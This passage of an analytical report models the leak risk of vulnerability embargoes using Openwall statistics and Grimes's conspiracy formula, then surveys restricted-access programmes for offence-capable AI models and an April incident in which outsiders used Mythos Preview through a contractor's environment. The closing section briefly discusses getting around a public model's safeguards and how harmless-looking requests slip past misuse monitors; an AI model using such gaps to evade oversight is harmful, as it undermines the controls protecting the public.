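The other two ended early for reasons that the tables don't give. The PHP flaws, at least one of which let an attacker run code on a web server, were published a day early after the participants agreed to move the date. Openwall's entry links to a message on the public list from the day before, so somebody may have already revealed some of the details. The eMudhra report was unusual because it concerned compromised certificates rather than a bug. Whoever controls a certificate authority's intermediate certificates can vouch for other websites. Members planned a 14-day embargo but agreed within a day to "treat the embargo period as over". Certificate revocations are public, so this secret would have been hard to keep no matter who held it.

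The four early endings in Openwall's table for 2023 look much like the three public traces of 2026. Two involved kernel flaws that somebody had posted about on a public mailing list, six and fifteen days before the report reached the private list. The third involved a flaw in Debian's version of the archiving tool cpio, which appeared in Debian's public bug tracker three days into the embargo. The reporter had submitted a related flaw in another program at the same time, with the same planned disclosure date, and that embargo held. The fourth involved a flaw in the kernel's packet filter, and a message went to a public mailing list about half a day after the report. The last two postings came after members of the private list had been told, so the dates alone can't rule out a leak.

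The record contains no confirmed leak by a list member in almost four years. It also contains no clear case of an embargo that ended early because someone else had found the flaw without any public hint, as happened with Heartbleed. The lack of such cases is a little surprising, because 6.9% of flaws in the Chrome data that Herr and colleagues studied had a second finder within a month. At that rate, three or four of the 218 recent flaws should have had one within a week or so. But if a second finder reports privately to the maker, the report doesn't show up in these tables unless the participants decide to publish sooner.

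### What zero leaks would still allow

Even after 218 embargoes without a leak by a member, a member may still leak the next one. The rule of three gives a ceiling on the chance of this. Suppose every embargo has the same small probability *p* of a leak by a member. The chance that *n* embargoes in a row pass without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make such a record very unlikely, so the rule sets the ceiling at the value of *p* for which this chance falls to 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

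For the 218 embargoes of 2025 and 2026, the 95% upper limit on the rate of leaks from members is 3/218, or 1.4%. If all ten early ends since 2023 had innocent causes, the limit falls to 3/364, or 0.8%. These are upper limits rather than likely rates, and a true rate of one in a thousand would fit the same record better. But a rate of 1.4% can't be ruled out at the 95% level, and at that rate we would expect about two leaks from members in the first ten months of 2026.

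The PHP and eMudhra cases remain unexplained. If both were leaks by members, the observed rate would be two in 218, or 0.9%, and the equivalent ceiling would be about 2.9%. Two emails explaining what happened would halve the uncertainty, because even the best public record of embargoes contains so little data.

The calculation also assumes that the embargoes are independent, but many are not. In April 2026 the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, sent the private list six messages about six flaws within a minute, all for release on the same day. If one had leaked, the others probably would have too. Counting each project's same-day releases as one embargo leaves roughly 190 embargoes and raises the ceiling from 1.4% to 1.6%.

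### When the early ends came

Five of the six recent embargoes that ended early did so within two days of the report reaching the lists, and the systemd embargo ended on the fifth day. In 2023, all four early ends came within about four days. If the risk of an early end were the same on every day of an embargo, the early ends would be more spread out, because the first two days account for at most a quarter of the total embargo time.

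This is probably because several of these secrets were already partly public when they arrived. The fix for Dirty Frag had been public for two days, and the ptrace fix had gone public earlier that day. The average of one early end per 290 days is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an extra week of secrecy. When a clue to the flaw is already public, the embargo fails quickly or not at all. For other flaws, the later days of an embargo seem to have been fairly safe, at least from visible early ends.

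A public clue doesn't usually end an embargo. In the tables for 2024 and 2025, at least 18 of 135 embargoed flaws had a fix or a discussion in public before the report reached the private list, including a curl flaw whose fix had been public for 47 days. None of those 18 embargoes ended before the planned date. A clue seems to be dangerous when the flaw is worth attacking and somebody is reading that project's changes, and both were true of the Linux kernel in May 2026.

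The kernel's record is better than that month suggests. Embargoes ended early for two of the 17 reports that Openwall files under Linux in 2026, or 12%, compared with three of the other 122. But the next twelve kernel embargoes after the ptrace flaw all lasted at least until their planned dates. Several covered escapes from a virtual machine to its host computer, which a serious attacker would value highly, and most of those embargoes were about five days long. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, but they are evidence against the idea that no embargo on a serious kernel flaw can last a few days now that outsiders are reading the commits.

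The May failures involved very few people, which may also matter. Spengler drew attention to both commits, and SiCk wrote exploits for both. If either had been away, the table might list two more kernel embargoes as having held, even though the fixes would have been just as public and other readers could still have attacked quietly.

### What the tables leave out

A covert leak would appear in these tables as an embargo that held, and so would an attack by somebody who had found the flaw independently. Dahlman's message of 8 January describes an attack at an unnamed software provider, in which a developer helped one customer copy other customers' data through the login service that systemd had opened. The provider wanted only a fix, and Dahlman did not expect any more details to come out. The table for 2025 shows no sign of the attack. The ceiling of 1.4% therefore applies only to leaks that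 end in publication, and the rate of covert leaks could be higher or lower.

The mean lengths also need careful reading, because they include embargoes that overran. In 2023, five reports stayed on the private lists for 131 to 307 days, which raised that year's mean to three times the median. Nobody had decided to keep them secret that long. When Solar Designer went through the old threads for his statistics, he found and posted issues that members had mishandled. In one case, VMware had published its advisory on the planned date, but nobody copied it to oss-security for four months.

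Some of this persisted in 2026. Nine embargoes ran for more than 15 days and together make up 317 of the year's 1,198 days of embargo. Without them, the mean drops from 8.6 days to 6.8, and the rate becomes one early end for about 240 days of embargo. Flaws in GNU sed and Kata Containers were public elsewhere within days of their planned dates, so the extra weeks were a lapse in bookkeeping. The longest of the nine, at 58 days, covered a supposed attack on the software that starts a computer, and the public message that disclosed it has "AI slop" in its subject line.

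These embargoes also had favourable conditions. The lists have few members, all of them vetted, and half of the embargoes lasted less than a week. Many of the flaws would interest few attackers, so members would have little reason to sell them. The 2026 table, for example, includes one flaw in an old terminal chat program and two that let a file evade an integrity checker. A larger group holding only the most valuable flaws might keep its secrets less well, but the tables don't show by how much.

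Reporters decide what to send to the lists, so Openwall's figures also omit vulnerabilities that leak before the distributors are told. The CUPS report leaked this way in 2024, so Openwall's table for that year shows no embargoes ending early, even though the leak is one of the clearest on record.

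## How fast does leak risk grow with the number of participants?

The linux-distros lists have at most 24 members, and a typical embargo there lasts about a week. Using their record to estimate the leak risk for a secret that fifty organisations must keep for six months requires a model of how risk grows with more participants and longer embargoes.

### The basic formula

Suppose that N participants hold a secret and that each has the same small chance, h, of leaking it on any given day. This h is the leak rate. One participant gets through one day without a leak with probability 1 − h. If participants leak independently of one another, all N of them get through t days with a probability of 1 − h multiplied by itself Nt times. For a small h, that product is almost exactly exp(−hNt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of at least one leak by day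 t is what remains:

1 − exp(−hNt)

Nt is the number of organisation-days, so in this formula ten participants who keep a secret for 70 days run the same risk of a leak as 70 participants who keep it for ten days.

At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the organisation-days. The chance of a leak is 1.0% when hNt is 0.01 and 9.5% when it is 0.1. Growth then slows, and the chance reaches 63% when hNt is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Doubling the number of participants multiplies the risk by 1 + exp(−hNt), where exp(−hNt) is the chance that the smaller group would have kept the secret. Doubling therefore nearly doubles the risk if the smaller group was very unlikely to leak, but barely changes it if a leak was already almost certain.

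CERT/CC writes, a little loosely, that the chance of a leak "increases exponentially with the number of parties involved". The chance that nobody leaks shrinks exponentially, but the chance of a leak grows at most in proportion to the number of parties. In CERT/CC's example, going from 100 parties to 1,000 raises the risk from about 10% to 63%, less than sevenfold.

Participants rarely all learn the secret on the same day. When they don't, the exponent is h times the sum of the days each participant held it. In the OpenSSL embargo of January 2026, the finder's firm and OpenSSL each held the secret for 44 days and up to 24 distributors held it for 14, for a total of up to 424 organisation-days. If the distributors had been told on the first day, the total would have been up to 1,144. Telling them later cut the exposure by almost two thirds without excluding any of them.

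### What the linux-distros record implies

Openwall's 2025 table lists 79 embargoes and its 2026 table lists 139. Their lengths add up to about 1,747 days. With 24 members, that makes about 42,000 organisation-days, or 115 organisation-years. Six embargoes ended early, and the estimate of h depends on how many of those six ended because a member leaked.

| Reading of the record | Leaks per 10,000 organisation-days | Leak risk, 10 participants for 7 days | Leak risk, 50 participants for 180 days |
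|---|---|---|---|
| Members caused all six early ends | 1.4 | 1.0% | 72% |
| Members caused the two unexplained ones | 0.5 | 0.3% | 35% |
| Members caused none, 95% ceiling | 0.7 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Members caused none, even odds of a clean record | 0.17 | 0.1% | 14% |

The top row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because outsiders or the reporter caused at least three of the six early endings. The ceiling in the third row comes from the rule of three (3 divided by 42,000). The last row uses the leak rate that would give a record this long a 50% chance of containing no leaks.

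All four readings agree that a small, short embargo, with ten participants like those on linux-distros holding a secret for a week, has roughly a 1% chance of leaking, or less. The readings disagree widely about fifty participants and 180 days, because that embargo alone would involve 9,000 organisation-days, the total for 47 average embargoes on the lists. The true figure could also be far below the range of 47% to 72%, because 47% is the most that the record allows if members caused none of the early ends.

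The total of 42,000 organisation-days is a high estimate. It counts 24 members, but a reporter can write to linux-distros alone, which has 20. The 2026 total also includes 317 days from the nine embargoes that ran past 15 days. Counting 20 members and leaving out the nine long embargoes reduces the total to about 28,600. The 95% ceiling on h then rises from 0.7 to 1.0 in 10,000, and the ceiling for fifty participants over 180 days rises from 47% to 61%. The small embargo still has a risk below 1% if members caused none of the early ends, and about 1.5% if they caused all six.

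### Comparison with the named cases

The same rates give rough predictions for cases where the number of participants is at least approximately known. The low end of each range uses 0.7 leaks per 10,000 organisation-days, and the high end uses 1.4.

| Case | Organisation-days | Predicted chance of a leak | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Under 60 | Under 1% | Rediscovery ended it |
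| OpenSSL, 2026 | 424 | 3% to 6% | It held |
| Kerberos 4, 2003 | About 560 | 4% to 8% | Hack4life leaked it |
| DNS flaw until the patch, 2008 | At least 1,584 | 11% to 20% | It held |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | About 3,000 | 19% to 35% | Outsiders inferred the flaw from public patches and AMD's message |
| Sun XDR library, 2003 | About 4,750 | 29% to 49% | Hack4life leaked it |

Some of these totals are rough. The Spectre and Meltdown figure assumes that all 14 known participants held the secret for 216 days. Most of them learned it much later, but other computer makers and cloud providers also knew. The Sun library figure assumes that about 50 makers held the secret for 95 days.

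Under the model, sixteen vendors had at least an 80% chance of keeping the DNS flaw secret for 99 days, so their success looks less lucky. The real chance was lower because other companies also knew. Across all six cases, the model predicts between 0.7 and 1.5 leaks, and Hack4life leaked two of the secrets. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since people remember some of these cases because they went wrong. The two leaks were also probably not independent, because somebody with access to one vendor's mail from CERT/CC could have taken both.

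Heartbleed doesn't fit the model. Half of its ten known participants had the secret for less than a day, and the chance of a leak under the model was less than 1%, yet rediscovery ended the embargo early.

### Risks that do not depend on the list

The model needs two more terms to cover cases like Heartbleed and the break-in at vendor-sec. Let r be the chance per day that rediscovery ends the secrecy, and let c be the chance per day that an intruder breaks into the channel that the participants share. Neither depends on N. The chance that the secret gets out by day t becomes

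1 − exp(−(hN + r + c)t)

In practice, it is often hard to tell h from r. When the linux-distros members divided up their duties, Solar Designer described the task of watching for premature publication as covering any issue that "leaks or is independently rediscovered". The difference hardly matters to users of the affected software on the day, but it does matter when deciding how many organisations to tell next time.

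Outsiders ended two recent embargoes, Dirty Frag and the ptrace flaw, by reading public fixes. Two in 1,747 days of embargo gives a rough value for r of 1.1 per 1,000 days. The 2017 studies imply values on either side of this, about 2.4 from the Chrome data, in which 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month, and about 0.16 from RAND's 5.7% a year. The Chrome figure counts people who privately told Google, so it overstates how often rediscovery ends an embargo.

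There is even less evidence for c. If a shared list suffers one break-in every ten years, c is about 0.3 per 1,000 days. Under these assumptions, r and c together add as much risk as 20 participants who each leak at the ceiling of 0.7 in 10,000. The next table shows the effect of halving the list or the wait.

| Participants | Days | Chance that the secret gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14 | 4.2% |
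| 12 | 14 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 14 | 2.0% |
| 24 | 7 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 14 | 11.1% |
| 50 | 14 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 7 | 5.7% |

With 24 participants, removing half of them lowers the risk by about a quarter, while halving the wait lowers it by half. Even removing 23 of the 24 would lower the risk only slightly more than publishing a week sooner. With 100 participants, leaks by participants make up most of the risk, so trimming the list helps nearly as much as shortening the wait. Trimming is worth considering when a list has many more than 20 participants and some of them don't need the secret. On a short list, trimming mostly leaves some users less protected and adds little secrecy.

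This supports CERT/CC's advice that a short embargo is the "more reliable" remedy. However, the formula assumes rediscovery is equally likely each day. When a fix is already public, as it was for Dirty Frag and ptrace, even a very short embargo can fail within hours.

The other exception is a channel that an intruder has already broken into. The vendor-sec intruder had access for at least 42 days before members heard about it. If a breach like this happens once every ten years, about 1.2% of days fall within one, so even a one-day embargo has at least that chance of starting during one. Cutting an embargo from 14 days to 7 lowers the chance of overlapping with such a breach only from about 1.5% to 1.3%, though it still halves the time the intruder has to use the flaw before users get a fix.

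### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

A physicist, David Robert Grimes, used nearly the same formula to judge whether large conspiracies could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gave each conspirator the same chance p of exposing the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. With N conspirators, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is

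φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out after t years is 1 − exp(−tφ). When Np is small, φ is almost the same as Np, and the formula matches the one for embargoes, with people and years in place of organisations and days.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the time of exposure.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Exposures per million people per year |
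|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately overestimated the number of people who knew each secret, because he wanted his assumptions to favour believers in conspiracies as much as possible. More people keeping a secret for the same time means a lower p. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom would not have known about the programme. If only 300 people had known, p would be 100 times higher. He then used the lowest of the three values of p for everything else. A faked moon landing would have involved up to 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, and would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.68 years. By the same formula, about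 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure.

#### The correction

Three days after publication, a reader spotted an error in the paper's curves for groups that shrink as conspirators die. In one curve, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, but the chance that something has already happened can't go down. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to a medical study in which "dead patients spring back into life". Grimes had multiplied the whole elapsed time by the leak rate at the end of the period, when few conspirators were left.

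Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced that product with an integral, which adds up the rate over every moment from the start:

1 − exp(−∫φ(t)dt)

His main results didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of people. But the error would matter for embargoes, because the group usually grows. For the OpenSSL embargo, the uncorrected method would count all 26 participants for all 44 days, giving 1,144 organisation-days instead of 424.

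The formula also limits the estimated risk, but only for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have no more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measured time in weeks instead of years and found that 886,640 drug company employees would have a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks. With time measured in years, the same group would take just over three years to reach that chance. Using hN directly as the rate avoids this problem, and the two methods agree for groups the size of an embargo.

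#### The biased sample

Other readers thought three cases were too few, especially since one of the rates was more than 50 times the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

A more basic objection is that a leak rate can be estimated only from secrets that were exposed. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, argues that these conspiracies may differ from hidden ones, which might punish talkers more harshly or choose members more carefully. A larger sample of exposed cases would have the same bias. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also finds Grimes's argument unsuccessful and thinks that some kinds of conspiracy don't tend to fail. Grimes had acknowledged the possible bias, but he expected his generous assumptions to outweigh it.

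Ross is right about the sample, because every case in it contains a leak and it could never have produced a rate of zero. This biases the estimated rate upward, while the inflated numbers of people bias it downward, and nobody can say which error is larger. The linux-distros record largely avoids the sampling problem because its tables include embargoes that held as well as those that ended early, but it still misses leaks that nobody noticed.

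#### Why his rate is so much lower

Grimes's lowest leak rate is about 4 in a million per person per year. The upper limit from the linux-distros record, 0.7 in 10,000 per day, is equivalent to 2.6% per organisation per year, more than 6,000 times higher. At Grimes's lowest rate, 100 people would have about a 1 in 130,000 chance of leaking a secret in a week. Ross calculates that they would take about 7,300 years to reach a 95% chance.

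Much of this gap arises because Grimes looked for the lowest plausible rate, whereas 2.6% is the highest rate consistent with a record with no leaks. At Grimes's rate, a group would almost certainly have no leaks in 115 organisation-years, even with several readers in each organisation. We therefore can't conclude from the linux-distros data that Grimes's rate is too low for embargoes.

There are still good reasons to expect a higher rate for embargoes. Several people in an organisation read the embargoed information, so the organisation's rate should be several times that of one person. A distributor has to work with the secret every day, changing code, building packages and filing bugs, and could publish something by mistake during any of these tasks, whereas conspirators mostly have to stay silent. Conspirators may also face prison if exposed, while a careless distributor risks little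 more than losing its place on the list.

People can also verify a leaked flaw without trusting its source, because anyone with the right software can test an exploit. By contrast, Ross points out that a drunken confession in a bar is unlikely to expose a conspiracy, because a stranger has no reason to believe it. Hack4life was anonymous and had no reputation, but the leaked text still forced MIT to publish within two days.

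### Are the assumptions sound?

#### Independence

The formula treats each participant's chance of leaking on each day as independent of all the others. Ross objects to this assumption in Grimes's model because someone who has kept a secret for years is more likely to keep it next year, and because conspirators can threaten one another into silence. The first reason also applies to embargoes. If some groups are careful and others are not, the groups still silent after three months will mostly be the careful ones, and their risk from then on will be lower than the average for all the groups.

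The same reasoning applies when h is unknown. Suppose there is an even chance that a group's members never leak and an even chance that they leak at a rate of 1.4 per 10,000 organisation-days. Putting the average rate of 0.7 into the formula gives fifty participants a 47% risk over 180 days. But the true risk is either zero or 72%, which averages 36%. Using the average rate therefore exaggerates the risk of large embargoes.

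Intrusions cause the opposite error. From January to October 2026, about four embargoes were open on the linux-distros lists on an average day, or about three without the nine long ones, and an intruder in one member's mail would have seen them all. The risk of an intrusion grows with calendar time, and the lists had only about 16,000 member-days of calendar time from January 2025 to October 2026. Dividing 3 by that gives a ceiling of 1.9 in 10,000 for intrusions that end in publication, rather than 0.7. At that rate, the ceiling for fifty participants over 180 days would be 81%. The same clean record is weaker evidence about intrusions than about accidents with a particular secret, so the higher ceiling doesn't mean that intrusions are common.

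#### Organisations or readers

CERT/CC notes that even a case with only a few vendors can involve hundreds of people. The lists' policy is meant to prevent this by letting members tell only colleagues who must work on the fix. In the 2017 discussion of the rules, John Haxby argued that if everyone in a company can read its bug tracker, an embargoed bug entered there "might as well be public". Solar Designer called this an exaggeration but agreed that entering the bug there would break the policy.

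A rough calculation supports both of them. Suppose an ordinary member has four readers and leaks at the ceiling of 0.7 in 10,000 per day, with each reader contributing a quarter of the risk. A member whose tracker shows the bug to 500 employees would then have an almost 0.9% chance of leaking each day, 125 times the ordinary rate, and about a 6% chance over a week. The bug would still be far from public, but that one company would add more risk than all the other members together. Most of the 500 would never open the entry, so the real figure is probably lower.

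Nobody publishes how many readers each member has, so outsiders can only count organisations. An organiser who can ask participants for that number should count readers instead. Two companies with three readers each are probably safer than one with a hundred.

#### Unequal members

An average leak rate doesn't show how the risk is divided among participants. Suppose that 23 of 24 participants each leak at a rate of 0.1 in 10,000 per day and the last leaks at 15 in 10,000, perhaps because its mail is easy to break into. The average is 0.7 in 10,000, the same as the ceiling from the lists.

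| Who holds the secret for 180 days | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| All 24 participants | 27% |
| The weak participant and 11 of the careful ones | 25% |
| The 23 careful participants | 4% |

An organiser who cuts the list in half at random has an even chance of keeping the weak participant, in which case the risk barely falls. Removing only the weak participant eliminates most of the risk. Under the formula for equal members, removing any one of the 24 would lower the risk by about a percentage point.

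The known leaks look more like this than like 24 equal risks. Hack4life's leaks of March and June 2003 may well have come from a single vendor. If they did, telling a smaller, randomly chosen group of vendors would probably also have failed to prevent them.

The weak participant is hard to identify in advance, and a clean history helps only a little. Even the weak participant in the example has a 98% chance of getting through a 14-day embargo without a leak, and about a one in three chance of getting through 50 in a row. Checking how participants store secrets and how many people can read them is likely to be more useful than checking whether they have leaked before.

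#### Later recruits

CERT/CC expects a wider audience to include more parties who are unused to embargoes or have other priorities. Organisers generally start with those who write the fix, then add companies that only need to install it. Members of linux-distros are closer to the first group, and Openwall vets them before they join, so their leak rate is likely to be too low for participants added later.

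Suppose the first 24 participants each have a 0.7 in 10,000 chance of leaking per day, and the next 26 are three times as likely to leak. Over 180 days, the risk of a leak is 72%, compared with 47% if all fifty leaked at the lower rate. The risk then grows faster than the number of participants, at least until it is high enough for the curve to flatten. The factor of three is only a guess, because nobody has measured how much more likely later recruits are to leak. But if companies with more experience keeping secrets are invited first, the last companies invited add the most risk. Shortening their advance notice also does the least harm, since they don't have to write the fix. In the example, telling the 26 newcomers only for the last 14 days would reduce the risk from 72% to 32%.

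## Which programmes restrict offence-capable models, and what has escaped from them?

AI developers have been quickly admitting more users to their restricted-access programmes. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations its offence-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Eight weeks later about 200 had access, and since October individual researchers have been able to apply for access to its successors. OpenAI, by contrast, began with identity checks that many people could pass and later added stricter levels. The US government has been arranging to see the strongest models before their release.

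### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to release its Mythos Preview model generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Eleven outside partners received the model: the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks by the launch date, so exposure began before then.

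The partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code, to test programs without seeing their source code, and to stage attacks on their own networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

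Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027 if counted from June. It thought those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing begins | 11 outside partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | First expansion | About 150 more organisations |
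| 12 June | US export-control order | All users of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, lose it |
| 1 July | The government lifts the order | A set of US organisations get Mythos 5 back |
| August | Anthropic's code-scanning product starts to use Mythos 5 | Business customers, through that product only |
| 6 October | Three tiers replace Glasswing | Any organisation or person who passes the checks for a tier |

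In August, Anthropic offered companies on its Enterprise plan scans of their own code and suggested patches, which let them benefit from the model without having unrestricted use of it (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

#### The three tiers

The October programme merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's tiers differ in what members may do, according to the conditions in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Microsoft's MAPP also has tiers, but they differ in how early Microsoft warns members.

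| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

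An individual who applies for the Defense tier shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. Applicants for the Red Team tier must also prove that they do this work professionally. For example, a testing firm can cite full membership of FIRST or a recent CVE credit, while a company's own team needs evidence such as a security certification and a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant together with the US government.

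The security requirements get stricter with each tier. Defense members need multi-factor authentication and must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys. Red Team members must also run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and limit outgoing network traffic. The Specialized tier adds single sign-on and malware protection. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so an organisation that overestimates its own security could still get in.

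Existing Glasswing members are moving to the Specialized tier. Up to about 5,000 people could have the least restricted version if all of the roughly 200 members move and each fills its 25 places, but many will use fewer. Administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Few embargoes have had a control this strict, and in 2024 VINCE offered vendors nothing like it.

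All tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members may work only on their own organisation's systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Those customers may receive finished work but may not write prompts for the model or see its raw output.

By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to watch for misuse. Customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing may keep it for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, until Anthropic can offer automated monitoring of records held on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic has less evidence to work from if one of these customers' accounts is stolen.

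#### A restricted version of a public model

What the restriction covers has changed since April. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and vetted users of Mythos get fewer of them. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and Fable 5 was in use by 12 June.

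Millions of people can therefore send prompts to the model that the tiers restrict. Anyone who found a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have much of what the vetted users have, without any participant leaking anything, and checking applicants' passports would not prevent this. The same is true of Claude Opus 5.5, which is also generally available. In Anthropic's tests on simulated attacks, it scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

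### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity verification, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they defend systems professionally. Individuals verify their own identity, companies request access for a team, and existing members can apply to move to a higher tier.

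OpenAI said in April that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By that count it was already much larger than Glasswing, which then had about 50 organisations. However, many Glasswing members are very large, and OpenAI's lower tiers give less access. The stricter tiers came with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses less security work. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on simulated attacks and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the scores don't show which model is more dangerous.

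A company applies by giving its name, a contact person and the work it plans to do. OpenAI's published participant terms make these answers part of the contract, so a false description of the work would be a breach. OpenAI also warned in April that it might restrict access to its most permissive models for customers who don't let it keep records, especially those who come through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of who is asking and why.

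The two companies have since converged, and both now offer quick identity checks for ordinary defensive work and slower reviews for offensive work. The main remaining difference on paper is that the US government has a formal role in choosing members of Anthropic's top tier.

### The US government's early access

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. A follow-up memo told national security agencies to set up a partnership with AI companies by October. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the partnership was to cover shared threat intelligence, joint testing of models, and help in securing them. The agencies include the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies, and the NSA's centre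 for AI security.

SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House asked AI companies in August to review a draft of the framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't say how many officials see a model early, what they may do with it, or who keeps records of their use. Both companies answer at least some of these questions for their own programmes.

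Events in June also cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, ten days after Glasswing's expansion, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access resumed on 1 July, but Anthropic's notice about Mythos 5 mentioned only a set of US organisations. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has had to withdraw its best models once has a strong reason to cooperate with the next request.

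On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and describe the commitments as voluntary. Under the accord the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and they have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors may well catch a badly run programme, but they also increase the number of people who can see the models.

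### Outsiders on launch day

The best-known escape from any of these programmes involved Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since 7 April, the day Glasswing was announced, and had got in through an Anthropic contractor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

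According to Bloomberg, the group met in a private online forum, was curious about unreleased models, and used this one regularly but not for security work. That may be true, but a group that used the model to break into companies would have had good reason to avoid reporters, so the case that became public was likely to be a harmless one. Covert leaks of embargoed vulnerabilities are also likely to go unreported.

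Anthropic is better placed to check the story than an embargo's organisers would be, because a developer that runs its model on monitored servers can read the prompts if it recorded them, while a coordinator can't see what a recipient does with a leaked advisory. If Anthropic logged the contractor's environment as it now logs most customers' use, it could have seen what the group asked for.

The fourteen days before the news came out are harder to explain. Anthropic was looking for misuse of a model it considered too dangerous to release. It appears from its statement to have learned of the intrusion from the press, but it may have had suspicions earlier. The outsiders were probably hard to spot because they sent harmless requests from an account that appeared legitimate, so a monitor looking for attacks would have found little to flag.

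Anthropic's published figure of about 50 organisations covered only those it had invited to use the model. It gave no count of its contractors, though this incident shows they could matter just as much. Perfect security at a Glasswing partner would not have prevented the escape.

Some of the October rules would make a similar route harder to use at a customer. Red Team and Specialized members must use accounts on the customer's own domain and devices that the customer controls. An outside testing firm must apply in its own name instead of using its client's access, and anyone who serves customers without approval can lose access. The rules don't cover Anthropic's own contractors, who work under their own contracts.

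### Weights and news

The outsiders in April got access to a running model but not to its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model without safeguards, logging or any way for the developer to stop it. Participants in these programmes send prompts and receive answers, never the weights, so a careless participant can leak access to an account but not the weights.

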